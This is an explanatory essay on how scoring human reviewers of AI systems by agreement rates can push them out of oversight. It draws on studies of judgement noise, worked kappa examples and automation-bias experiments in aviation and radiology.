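# How consistency metrics can push human reviewers out of AI oversight

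## What human reviewers are for and how they are scored

A human reviewer is a person with the task and the authority to check an AI system's output and change it where they think it is wrong. An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject that output. Insurers, hospitals, social media companies, AI developers and armed forces all use reviewers of some kind, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Organisations that pay for review want to know whether their reviewers are good, and they often measure this by counting how many of a reviewer's decisions match somebody else's or the machine's.

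*The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019), an investigation for The Verge, describes how moderators were scored at a Phoenix office where the contractor Cognizant moderated posts for Facebook. Moderators sometimes waited by the car of a quality checker, whom Newton calls Randy, to argue that he had audited them wrong, for example because a picture did show a full areola. Each ruling against a moderator lowered a score that started at 100, and a score below 95 put the moderator's job at risk. Facebook called the score "accuracy", but it measured how often auditors agreed with the moderator. Another moderator, Miguel, observed that if he and the auditor both let through an obvious sale of heroin, the decision would count as correct.

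These moderators were judging reported posts rather than a machine's verdicts, but organisations can score the reviewers of AI systems in the same way. Such scores count a difference of judgement as a mistake, regardless of who was right. The question is whether they lead organisations to overrule reviewers, reduce their number or remove them, or whether reviewers lose their role for other reasons, possibly including that the machine does the job better.

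### What a reviewer can be there to do

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) examines laws that add a person to automated decisions and finds that policymakers rarely say what the person is supposed to do. It lists nine possible roles, from correcting mistakes to preserving jobs, and points out that nobody can tell whether a person improves a system without knowing that person's role. Four roles matter most for scoring, and a measure that suits one can be useless for another.

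The most familiar job of a human reviewer is catching errors. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MIDAS to identify fraud among benefit claimants, and for a time MIDAS charged people and began garnishing their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The cases that reached a person may have differed from the rest, so review may not explain the whole gap, and 44% is still a high error rate. To measure how well reviewers do this job, an organisation needs to count both the system's mistakes they caught and the correct outputs they made wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) goes further and judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

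A reviewer may also have information that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment, assuming that a blood transfusion will be available. The estimate does not hold for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows about the refusal should override it. An auditor who later sees only the software's input data, which doesn't include the patient's religion, will record the override as a mistake. To score the override fairly, the auditor has to find out whether the extra fact was true and whether it mattered.

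Even complete information does not settle contested cases. Facebook had always required moderators to remove a post declaring hatred of all men, but in January 2019 it told them to make allowance for a recent break-up. A moderator who made that allowance in December risked losing a point, as did one who failed to make it for an identical post in February. For decisions like these, it makes more sense to check whether the reviewer's reasons fall within the rules than to count matches.

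The reviewer's remaining job is to answer for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues think a person can fairly bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, the reviewer may become a "moral crumple zone", a term for the human operator who absorbs the blame for an accident and so shields the technology and the people who built or bought it. Working conditions, such as how many minutes a reviewer gets per case and what happened to the last one who said no, show whether a reviewer has what they need to be responsible, while a count of right and wrong decisions does not.

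Some of the other roles on the list have little to do with making correct decisions. A legislator may want a human reviewer only to slow the process down. If a manager then measures throughput, the reviewer will score worst when doing exactly what the legislator intended.

The reviewer's job is easier to define and score for a narrow tool than for a general-purpose one. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), which draws its argument from policing, describes the reviewer of a risk score as someone who judges whether the output makes sense in its wider context, without examining how the tool works. A language model that summarises a case file is doing the analyst's work, so the reviewer can find its errors only by already knowing the right analysis or by redoing it. Relins and Birks add that much open-ended text has no settled standard of correctness.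 An organisation that still wants a score has little to compare against except another opinion.

### Consistency, agreement and being right

Consistency means giving the same answer to cases that are alike in every relevant respect. People are often bad at it. Crootof and colleagues cite research on juvenile court judges who gave higher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. Unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be identical is called noise, and the people being judged have good reason to want less of it. A trained algorithm should return the same output for the same input, though language models are an exception because they usually choose their words partly at random.

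A consistent answer can still be wrong, though. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy will show 72 every day to somebody who weighs 70. The scale is reliable, because it gives the same reading each time, but it is not valid, because the reading is wrong. Its fault is statistical bias, meaning error that runs in the same direction on average, and repeated weighing does not remove it. If a second scale of the same make has the same fault and a third correctly reads 70, the two faulty scales agree and the accurate one is the outlier. A steady error is easier to correct than an erratic one, because it can be subtracted once somebody knows about it, but finding it requires a known weight.

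An organisation scores reviewers against a reference standard, which is whatever the organisation treats as the right answer. This may be a diagnosis that arrives months later, an auditor's view, or the machine's own output. A reviewer's agreement score is the share of their decisions that match the standard.

Medical regulators use these words more strictly. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) reserves the term "reference standard" for the best available method of establishing whether a patient has a condition, applied without using the result of the test under study. If a manufacturer can compare its test only with a lesser method, the FDA recommends doing the same calculations but calling the result "percent agreement" and avoiding terms that imply accuracy. Two tests can agree and both be wrong,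 and a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, has the same limitations. Under the FDA's terminology, what Facebook called accuracy was percent agreement.

A reviewer who improves a system's decisions can score lower than one who approves everything. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right. One reviewer overrides 12 of them, 8 rightly and 4 wrongly, so 94 of the final decisions are right. Another approves everything, so 90 are right. If their employer scores them against the system's output, the first reviewer gets 88% and the second gets 100%.

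### From a score to a smaller review team

A chain of events by which such a score could cost reviewers their place would run like this:

1. The organisation chooses a benchmark.
2. It counts disagreement with the benchmark as error.
3. Reviewers come under pressure to conform, or begin to look redundant.
4. The organisation cuts review.

The chain is plausible because opposite records can lead to the same cut in human review. Reviewers who often disagree with the machine look like a source of error, while those who rarely disagree look like an expense that changes nothing. Either record could serve as an exit criterion, the result at which an organisation reduces or ends human review, even though neither shows who was right.

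However, an organisation can break this chain at any point. It can choose a benchmark that depends on neither the reviewer nor the machine, such as a biopsy, so that a mismatch is much better evidence of a mistake. It can also log overrides without marking them as errors, and treat a cluster of them as a sign that the system needs work. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who corrects individual AI outputs and also reports the pattern to the people who can redesign or retrain the system.

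Pressure to conform may also affect individual reviewers without changing the amount of human review. Cognizant never met Facebook's 95% target for a sustained period, and its score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s. Moderators lost their jobs over their scores, Newton reported, but the Phoenix site still had about 1,000 of them, and people still made the decisions. Evidence that a metric pushes out particular reviewers therefore doesn't show that it reduces human review. Institutions can also move toward more human involvement. After a class action over MIDAS, Michigan committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

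### What removal looks like

An organisation can cut review while keeping its reviewers by showing them only a sample of cases. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers check a random 5%. They will see about five of the wrong decisions. That may be enough to roughly estimate the error rate, but it doesn't help the people affected by the other 95 or so.

In another arrangement, people review only the cases in which somebody objects. European law takes a similar approach when it gives people the right to obtain human intervention in an automated decision. However, Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that no guidance exists on how to judge the quality of that review. Review on appeal also depends on people learning that a decision has gone against them and having the energy to fight it. MIDAS sent its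 questionnaires to mailboxes that claimants often did not check, and the garnishing began if they did not reply. Mistakes in a person's favour will rarely surface, since few people appeal against decisions that benefit them.

An organisation can also end review altogether, as Michigan did for a time with part of its fraud work. Outsiders can see that, but it is much harder for them to spot a reviewer who keeps the job but cannot in practice disagree, because the reviewer has no time to look, has no permission to change anything, or loses points for each override. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, can have the same effect without any pressure from managers. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, and of oversight that becomes symbolic and creates an illusion of control. Such a reviewer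 would fail the test of "meaningful human control" used in debates over weapons, because that test requires people to have enough knowledge, time and authority to direct a system and answer for what it does.

A reviewer in that position would probably almost never override the machine, but neither would a conscientious reviewer whose machine is nearly always right. The override rate alone therefore cannot distinguish them.

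### Other reasons to cut review

An organisation that scored its reviewers harshly and then got rid of them may have done so to cut costs, not because of the scores. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang's account of an industry panel they held for business students in New Zealand, quotes a senior manager at a multinational whose goal was to shrink an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months, and who wanted to find out how AI could make that possible. The manager started with the staffing target, and no measure of agreement played a part in it.

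A high volume of work can weaken review even when every reviewer keeps their job. According to Tate and Yang, someone with a generative AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then needs hours to correct it. Reviewing used to take about a fifth of the total effort and now takes more than four fifths. Experts who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go".

Staff shortages are different because the people are already missing before anyone decides to do without them. Relins and Birks describe British public services that turn to AI because demand is rising while budgets shrink. Tate and Yang warn that when worn-out experts resign, their employers may replace them with juniors who are more willing to trust and approve AI-generated text.

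The work can also harm reviewers. Randy left the Phoenix site after about a year and was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. He still pictured a stabbing from one of the videos every day. A company may protect its reviewers by handing such material to a machine, whatever their scores were.

Dates and documents can help distinguish these explanations. If a budget set the number of reviewers before anyone had computed a score, the score did not cause the cut, though managers may well have used it afterwards to defend the decision. If the organisation wrote down an exit criterion in advance and then acted on it, that is much stronger evidence that the metric caused the cut.

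The AI may also be more accurate than the reviewer. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical rules since the 1950s, and large meta-analyses across many fields have supported the case for the rules. If a reviewer's overrides introduce more errors than they fix, an organisation that wants fewer errors is right to stop them, although it may still want a person to give reasons or take responsibility. To find out whether overrides do this, the organisation has to compare the system alone with the system plus reviewer, against a reference standard independent of both. A score that measures agreement with the AI's output cannot show this, because the AI would score 100% by definition.

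## Why variation between reviewers is not always error

Some of the best evidence for valuing consistency comes from a study in which formulas built from psychologists' own judgments were more accurate than the psychologists. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had all assessed the same 861 psychiatric patients. They saw only each patient's profile on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

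For each psychologist, Goldberg worked out a linear formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores in the profile. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 formulas predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on.

Accuracy here means the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average formula 0.31. This small gain held up on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

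A formula that copies a psychologist's judgments can outperform the psychologist because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist will rate the same profile differently from one day to the next, for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. A formula applies the same weights every time, so it keeps whatever was sound in the psychologist's approach and removes the day-to-day variation. Goldberg quotes two earlier researchers, Dudycha and Naylor, who had concluded that once somebody has captured a person's strategy, the person should be "removed from the system and replaced by his own strategy". Goldberg's results supported their conclusion, and Goldberg added that formulas are cheaper than professionals.

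### What the formula left out

Goldberg's figures also show that the formula dropped something useful along with the wobble. Goldberg used an equation from earlier research on judgement that splits a person's accuracy, r, into two parts:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

The first part is the accuracy that comes from adding up weighted scores. Re is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, G is how closely the psychologist's formula matches that best one, and Rs is how closely the psychologist sticks to their own formula. The second part covers everything else in the psychologist's ratings. C would be zero if this remaining variation were purely random, and above zero if psychologists sometimes spotted a meaningful combination of scores that a weighted sum cannot express.

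For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. A formula is perfectly consistent, so its Rs is 1 and its accuracy is G × Re, or 0.31. Replacing the psychologist with the formula therefore added about 0.07 to accuracy through perfect consistency and removed a little under 0.05 that came from valid judgement. The formula was more accurate because the gain exceeded the loss, but the loss was not trivial.

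Goldberg then averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. Averaging cancels much of the random variation, since one person's random errors rarely coincide with everyone else's, and the pooled rating scored 0.35. A formula fitted to the pooled rating scored only 0.33. Because averaging had already removed most of the random variation and C had risen to 0.13, the formula now lost more accuracy than it gained. Goldberg thought pooling might generally improve accuracy more than modelling does, but pooling is very inefficient because every psychologist has to judge every case.

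The psychologists' inconsistency also mattered less than the wrong weights they gave the scores. A linear formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46, which was 0.18 higher than the psychologists, and perfect consistency closed only 0.03 of that gap. Wrong weights accounted for much of the rest. The formula for the pooled rating did hardly better than the formulas for individual psychologists, which suggests that the psychologists shared many of the same wrong weights, which greater consistency would not have corrected.

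The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew a stronger conclusion from this kind of result. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (2019), he argued that most human errors are better viewed as random noise and that organisations should replace people with algorithms "whenever possible". Goldberg's data support replacing a single psychologist who has only 11 numbers to go on, but they give less support to the claim that noise was the main problem.

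### The broken leg

Goldberg's psychologists and formulas worked from identical information, but human reviewers often have facts that are missing from a system's input. Paul Meehl, who had collected the ratings that Goldberg used, gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but any sensible person who learns that the professor has just broken a leg would abandon that estimate.

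The formula has no term for a broken leg because hardly anyone in its data had one. Its designers could add a term, but the next professor might have a sick child or a flooded kitchen instead, and no one could list every such fact. The patient who refuses a blood transfusion in Crootof and colleagues' example is also a broken-leg case.

Suppose two reviewers get the professor's file, but only one has heard about the broken leg. They will disagree because they have different facts, and both may have reasoned well from what they knew. Their disagreement is not noise, but a manager who only counts mismatches will record it as noise.

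Meehl did not mean the example to justify overriding formulas in general. In every study he reviewed for the book, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians, even though the clinicians in several studies had extra information. Meehl and others later argued that people who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question by itself. A caseworker can feel just as certain because a claimant sounded evasive on the phone, but that impression is not easy to verify and does not settle the question on its own.

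### Bias, noise and the kinds of noise

Kahneman became interested in noise after an experiment at an insurance company, which he described in an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). About 50 underwriters each priced the same realistic cases. Executives expected two randomly chosen underwriters to differ by about 10% of their average, as with quotes of $9,500 and $10,500. The actual difference was 50%, as with quotes of $7,500 and $12,500, and nobody in the company had been aware of it.

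Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made the general case in their book *Noise* (2021). Its central equation is an old one from statistics:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between each judgement and the right answer. It equals bias squared plus noise squared, where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how widely they scatter. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that this equation is completely trivial and extremely important, because it puts noise on the same footing as bias. If bias stays the same, any reduction in noise makes the judgements more accurate overall.

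That condition matters when an organisation pushes its staff to agree. Suppose an insurance claim is worth $1,000. Four assessors value it at $1,200 and a fifth values it correctly. The average error, or bias, is $160, so bias squared is 25,600. Noise squared is 6,400, and the mean squared error is 32,000. All of the noise exists because the one correct assessor disagreed with the others. If a manager gets the fifth assessor to value the claim at $1,200 too, noise falls to zero, but bias rises to $200 and the mean squared error rises to 40,000.

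The company could instead use the average of the five valuations, $1,160, as everybody's answer. That also removes all the noise and cuts the mean squared error to 25,600, but it leaves the bias unchanged. Kahneman recommends averaging, and told his interviewer that taking 12 underwriters would eliminate the noise and leave only the bias. Averaging 12 independent judgements would actually reduce the noise to about 29% of its original size. The average takes account of the dissenter's valuation, which a rule that rewards matching the majority would discard.

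*Noise* breaks the scatter down further. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, sets out the parts, whose squares again add up to the whole:

- Level noise is the difference between people's average severity. One judge gives longer sentences than another across the board.
- Stable pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular kinds of case. A lenient judge may be unusually hard on repeat offenders, while a colleague is hard on those who prey on the elderly.
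- Occasion noise is variation within one person, caused by mood, the weather or the time of day.

Pattern noise is the book's name for the last two together, and it is usually larger than level noise.

Occasion noise carries almost no information about a case. If a reviewer approves a claim in the morning but would have refused the identical claim after lunch, the difference has nothing to do with the claimant. Level noise often reflects different thresholds for approval. Two reviewers may agree on how risky a loan is but disagree about how much risk the bank should take. The bank should settle that question by policy, and can then fairly expect its reviewers to follow the policy.

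Real knowledge is most likely to show up as stable pattern noise. A pharmacist who once worked on a kidney ward may keep querying doses that colleagues approve, and may be right to. Dhar mentions the objection that such variation is simply people fitting their judgement to the case, and answers that it still makes the outcome less certain for whoever is being judged. Prejudice can also show up as stable pattern noise, as when a judge is consistently harsher on defendants of one race.

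The book's recommended test cannot separate the two. In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic cases to a group of interchangeable staff and measures how far their answers spread. Kahneman points out that nobody needs to know the correct answers to do this. An audit is therefore possible in fields where the truth takes years to emerge, but it cannot show whether the pharmacist or the rest of the team is right.

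### Who decides which variation is unwanted

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a piece in the Michigan Law Review, objects that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein define noise as unwanted and so never have to explain who decides what is wanted. If some judges are lenient and others about average, why should the lenient ones count as noisy?

Kahneman told Nesterak in an interview that the concept of noise applies to an organisation that wants to speak with one voice. He would not want film reviewers to agree, or members of a team who have different expertise and each judge part of a problem. Whether the concept applies to people who check an AI system therefore depends largely on whether they are interchangeable. Underwriters are, at least from the customer's side, since nobody should pay more because of who happened to pick up the file. Reviewers whose job is to find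 a system's mistakes are more like the mixed team, and the organisation benefits from their differences when one finds a mistake that another missed.

In *Understanding Noise in Human Judgments*, a 2022 set of replies to Kahneman in Issues in Science and Technology, a psychologist from the University of Oregon argues that treating all variability as bad is itself a judgement error. The psychologist accepts that a 50% difference between underwriters is too much. But uniform minimum sentences, for instance, may have made American courts more equal while also helping to fill the prisons. The psychologist plants several kinds of conifer along a river because a single disease could kill a wood of only firs. Reviewers who have all learned to judge alike are vulnerable in a similar way, since a mistake that gets past one of them will probably get past them all.

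Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Noise in Cognition*, defend even the variation within a single person. They cite research in which people who were given the same choice between two gambles of similar value a second time changed their minds about a quarter of the time. They argue that the brain cannot weigh every possible hypothesis, so it samples a few at a time, partly at random, and that the randomness helps it avoid getting stuck on the first plausible idea. If they are right, a reviewer who looks at a difficult case twice may think of something new the second time. That is useful while the reviewer is still searching for an explanation, but it doesn't make it any fairer for the final ruling to depend on which day the reviewer sees the case.

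Another criticism is that replacing noisy people with a machine can turn their noise into statistical bias, even though the machine is perfectly consistent. Many AI systems learn from past human decisions, and the Michigan piece argues that a model can pick up the quirks in those decisions and apply them to everyone. Goldberg's formulas similarly reproduced the wrong weights their psychologists had in common. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, concedes that algorithms can encode discrimination but still thinks that properly constructed ones hold a great deal of promise for reducing it. These positions are compatible. Organisations need to test whether a given algorithm is less biased than the people it replaces, because the algorithm's consistency is no evidence either way.

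Kahneman allows one general exception to his view that noise only does harm. He told an interviewer that noise is very useful where there is a selection process, because evolution works by random variation followed by selection. An organisation can set up its own selection process by having somebody look into the cases on which its reviewers disagree.

### Two reviewers and 10,000 cases

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 400 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case, catches 160 of the mistakes (40%), and wrongly overrides 96 of the 9,600 correct outputs (1%). The final decisions contain 336 mistakes, 240 that the reviewer missed and 96 that the reviewer introduced, which is 16% fewer than the AI made alone. The reviewer agreed with the AI in 9,744 cases, an agreement score of 97.4%. A colleague who approves everything scores 100% and leaves all 400 mistakes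 in place.

Now add a second reviewer with the same catch rate and the same rate of wrong overrides. Assume that the two are independent given the truth. This means that when the AI has made a mistake, the second reviewer is no more likely to catch it because the first one did, and likewise for wrong overrides. Both of them will then catch 16% of the mistakes (0.4 × 0.4), or 64 cases, and both will wrongly override about one correct output. Their decisions fall out like this:

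| | Second reviewer overrides | Second reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer overrides | 65 | 191 | 256 |
| First reviewer accepts | 191 | 9,553 | 9,744 |
| Total | 256 | 9,744 | 10,000 |

They make the same choice in 9,618 cases, or 96.2%. That sounds impressive, but two people who each overrode 2.56% of cases at random would also agree most of the time, simply because both accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

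kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that both reviewers would override or both would accept a case if each chose which cases to override at random. That is 0.0256 × 0.0256 + 0.9744 × 0.9744, or 0.950. Kappa is therefore (0.962 − 0.950) ÷ (1 − 0.950), or about 0.23 with unrounded figures. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these two reviewers seem to barely share a standard.

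Yet together the two reviewers flag 256 of the AI's 400 mistakes, while either one alone flags 160. They also raise 191 false alarms, which matches a number in the table only by coincidence. If managers trained the pair to make identical decisions without changing either person's catch rate, kappa would rise to 1 and the pair would flag 160 mistakes. If the two had complementary strengths and never caught the same mistake, kappa would drop to about −0.02 and they would flag 320.

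Real reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, because some mistakes are hard for everybody to see, so a second reviewer will usually add less than this example suggests. A low kappa can also mean that the reviewers are careless, as a suspicious manager would assume. Two people who each override 2.56% of cases at random have a kappa of zero, and together they flag only about 20 of the 400 mistakes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) lists several things that low agreement may reveal, including an ambiguous task, more than one valid interpretation, and people who apply the rules inconsistently. Kappa does not distinguish between them, and where the labels themselves are open to dispute, there may be no single correct answer to check against.

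The second reviewer helps to find 96 more mistakes, but this is useful only if the organisation acts on the reviewers' objections sensibly. If it changes the AI's output whenever either reviewer objects, it fixes 256 mistakes and introduces 191, leaving 335. If it changes the output only when both object, it fixes 64 and introduces one, leaving 337. One reviewer working alone left 336, so under either rule the organisation would double its wage bill with almost no effect on the number of mistakes.

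The benefit comes from sending the 447 flagged cases to a third person. If this adjudicator is always right, 144 mistakes remain. If the adjudicator is right 80% of the time, about 233 remain, which is far fewer than 336. The adjudicator looks at less than 5% of all cases. Among the 382 on which the reviewers disagree, the AI is wrong about half the time, compared with 4% overall and 1.5% when both reviewers accept its output. A manager who treats these disagreements as a quality problem and trains reviewers to agree loses the best available guide to where the AI goes wrong.

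### When a reviewer adds errors

The same reviewer can do harm if the AI is good enough. Every correct output is an opportunity for a wrong override, and as the AI improves, there are more of those opportunities and fewer mistakes left to catch. Review reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × AI error rate > false-override rate × (1 − AI error rate)

With a catch rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 1%, the two sides are equal when the AI is wrong about 2.44% of the time. The next table follows the reviewer through three AI systems, assuming that neither rate changes:

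| AI error rate | AI's mistakes in 10,000 cases | Caught | Wrong overrides | Mistakes after review | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 160 | 96 | 336 | 97.4% |
| 2.44% | 244 | 98 | 98 | 244 | 98.0% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 20 | about 100 | about 130 | 98.8% |

At an error rate of 0.5%, the reviewer more than doubles the number of mistakes. An organisation that ended review at this point could have sound evidence for doing so, but that evidence would not come from its agreement scores. The reviewer's agreement score is highest in the row where the reviewer does the most damage and lowest in the row where the reviewer helps.

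Dhar suspects that much human review falls on the wrong side of this line. He says the common belief that humans and machines together decide better than machines alone is likely wishful thinking. In financial markets, where he uses machines to trade professionally, he finds that people worsen a good model's results when they impose their own judgement on it. Trading models suit his argument, since they draw on many more factors than a person can keep in mind. By contrast, the audit of Michigan's fully automated fraud findings showed that 93% of them were wrong. A reviewer who caught 40% of those mistakes would have reduced the total number of errors even while overturning every correct finding.

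Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally serious, which they often aren't. When the AI's error rate is 0.5%, the reviewer makes about 100 wrong overrides to catch 20 mistakes. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, that is worthwhile if a missed mistake does more than about five times as much harm as a wrong override. A pharmacist who needlessly delays 100 prescriptions to call the doctor, but stops 20 dangerous ones, probably does more good than harm. The review may well not be worthwhile if the wrong overrides deny 100 people a benefit they are owed.

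An organisation in this position can limit what reviewers are allowed to override instead of choosing between full review and none. At an AI error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who catches 40% of the mistakes reduces the total only if they wrongly override fewer than about one correct output in 500. Few people could manage that on general impressions, but they might if they overrode the AI only when they could cite a "broken leg", a specific fact that was missing from the system's input and that somebody else could verify. Suppose that under this rule the reviewer catches only 10% of the mistakes but wrongly overrides one correct output in 5,000. In 10,000 outputs, the reviewer then fixes five mistakes and introduces two, so the total falls from 50 to 47.

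Dhar similarly proposes to keep human attention for real edge cases, but he admits that they are hard to recognise, as he found when COVID-19 hit the markets. Managers have a related difficulty with the break-even rule, because they need to know how often the AI is wrong, how many of its mistakes the reviewer catches and how many correct outputs the reviewer spoils. They can estimate the last two by planting cases whose answers they know.

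## Experiments on reviewers who follow the machine

Experiments show that automation bias can sharply cut a reviewer's catch rate once the reviewer has seen the machine's answer, but the break-even rule treats that rate as fixed. Reviewers who accept the machine's answer without checking it catch fewer mistakes, and their agreement scores go up.

Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 40% of the AI's 400 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, starts to approve some cases without examining them:

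| Share of cases examined | Mistakes caught | Wrong overrides | Mistakes after review | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 160 | 96 | 336 | 97.4% |
| 50% | 80 | 48 | 368 | 98.7% |
| 10% | 16 | about 10 | about 394 | 99.7% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 400 | 100% |

A manager who sees overrides fall by 90% may correctly conclude that the reviewer's salary now buys very little, but also assume that the AI has improved when it is as bad as before.

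A better AI also raises the score. When the AI was wrong in only 0.5% of cases, this reviewer scored 98.8% by examining every case, almost exactly the score for skipping half the cases here.

### A simulated cockpit

Much of the early research on automation bias comes from aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an influential experiment, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students completed eight short simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that alerted them to these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned them that the aid was imperfect but said the gauges and map were always right.

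Of 100 events, the aid prompted students correctly on 88, failed to prompt them on six, and gave wrong instructions on six. Students with the aid failed to respond to 41% of the events it missed, compared with 3% for students without it. Failing to act because the machine gives no prompt is an omission error. Following a wrong instruction is a commission error, and students with the aid did this 65% of the time, although the instruments in front of them contradicted the instruction.

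On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94% reliable, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain these results. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. Going by Skitka's figures, the aid added about 11 correct responses on the events it got right and lost about six on the events it got wrong. But these students were hardly more accurate than the aid itself. A student who always obeyed it would have been right 88 times, with an agreement score of 100%. Reading every instrument perfectly would have raised the number of correct responses to 100 but lowered the agreement score to 88%.

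Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a more realistic simulator. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). They had five other indicators to check, and they later said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.

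Skitka's team tried several remedies on another 144 students. Telling them they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining omission and commission errors beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

Adding a second crew member did not help either. Two people who rely on the same machine will tend to miss the same mistakes. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they were not monitoring full-time, but most human reviewers also have other work.

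### Doctors who see the answer first

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

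| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who graded all 40 correctly would have agreed with the supposed AI on only 28 of them, or 70%.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The simulated AI was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which would make it a poor product. All the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 they would have got right on their own.

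*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some of the scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable when they worked alone but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group had only three readers, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Like Dratsch's results, though, it implies that an organisation that replaces veteran reviewers with cheaper beginners will get more agreement and less checking.

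Radiologists may also examine a mammogram less carefully when the AI has found nothing suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them. The readers also spent less time on these cases.

Reviewers may also follow the machine to protect themselves. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker imagines a doctor who overrules an AI, turns out to be wrong and has to defend the decision. Agreeing with the AI could feel less risky.

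Language models give doctors reasons as well as an answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%.

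The training evidently did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice, but bad advice may not explain the whole gap between the groups. The doctors given flawed recommendations had good advice on only three cases instead of six, so they may have lost points because they had less help. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

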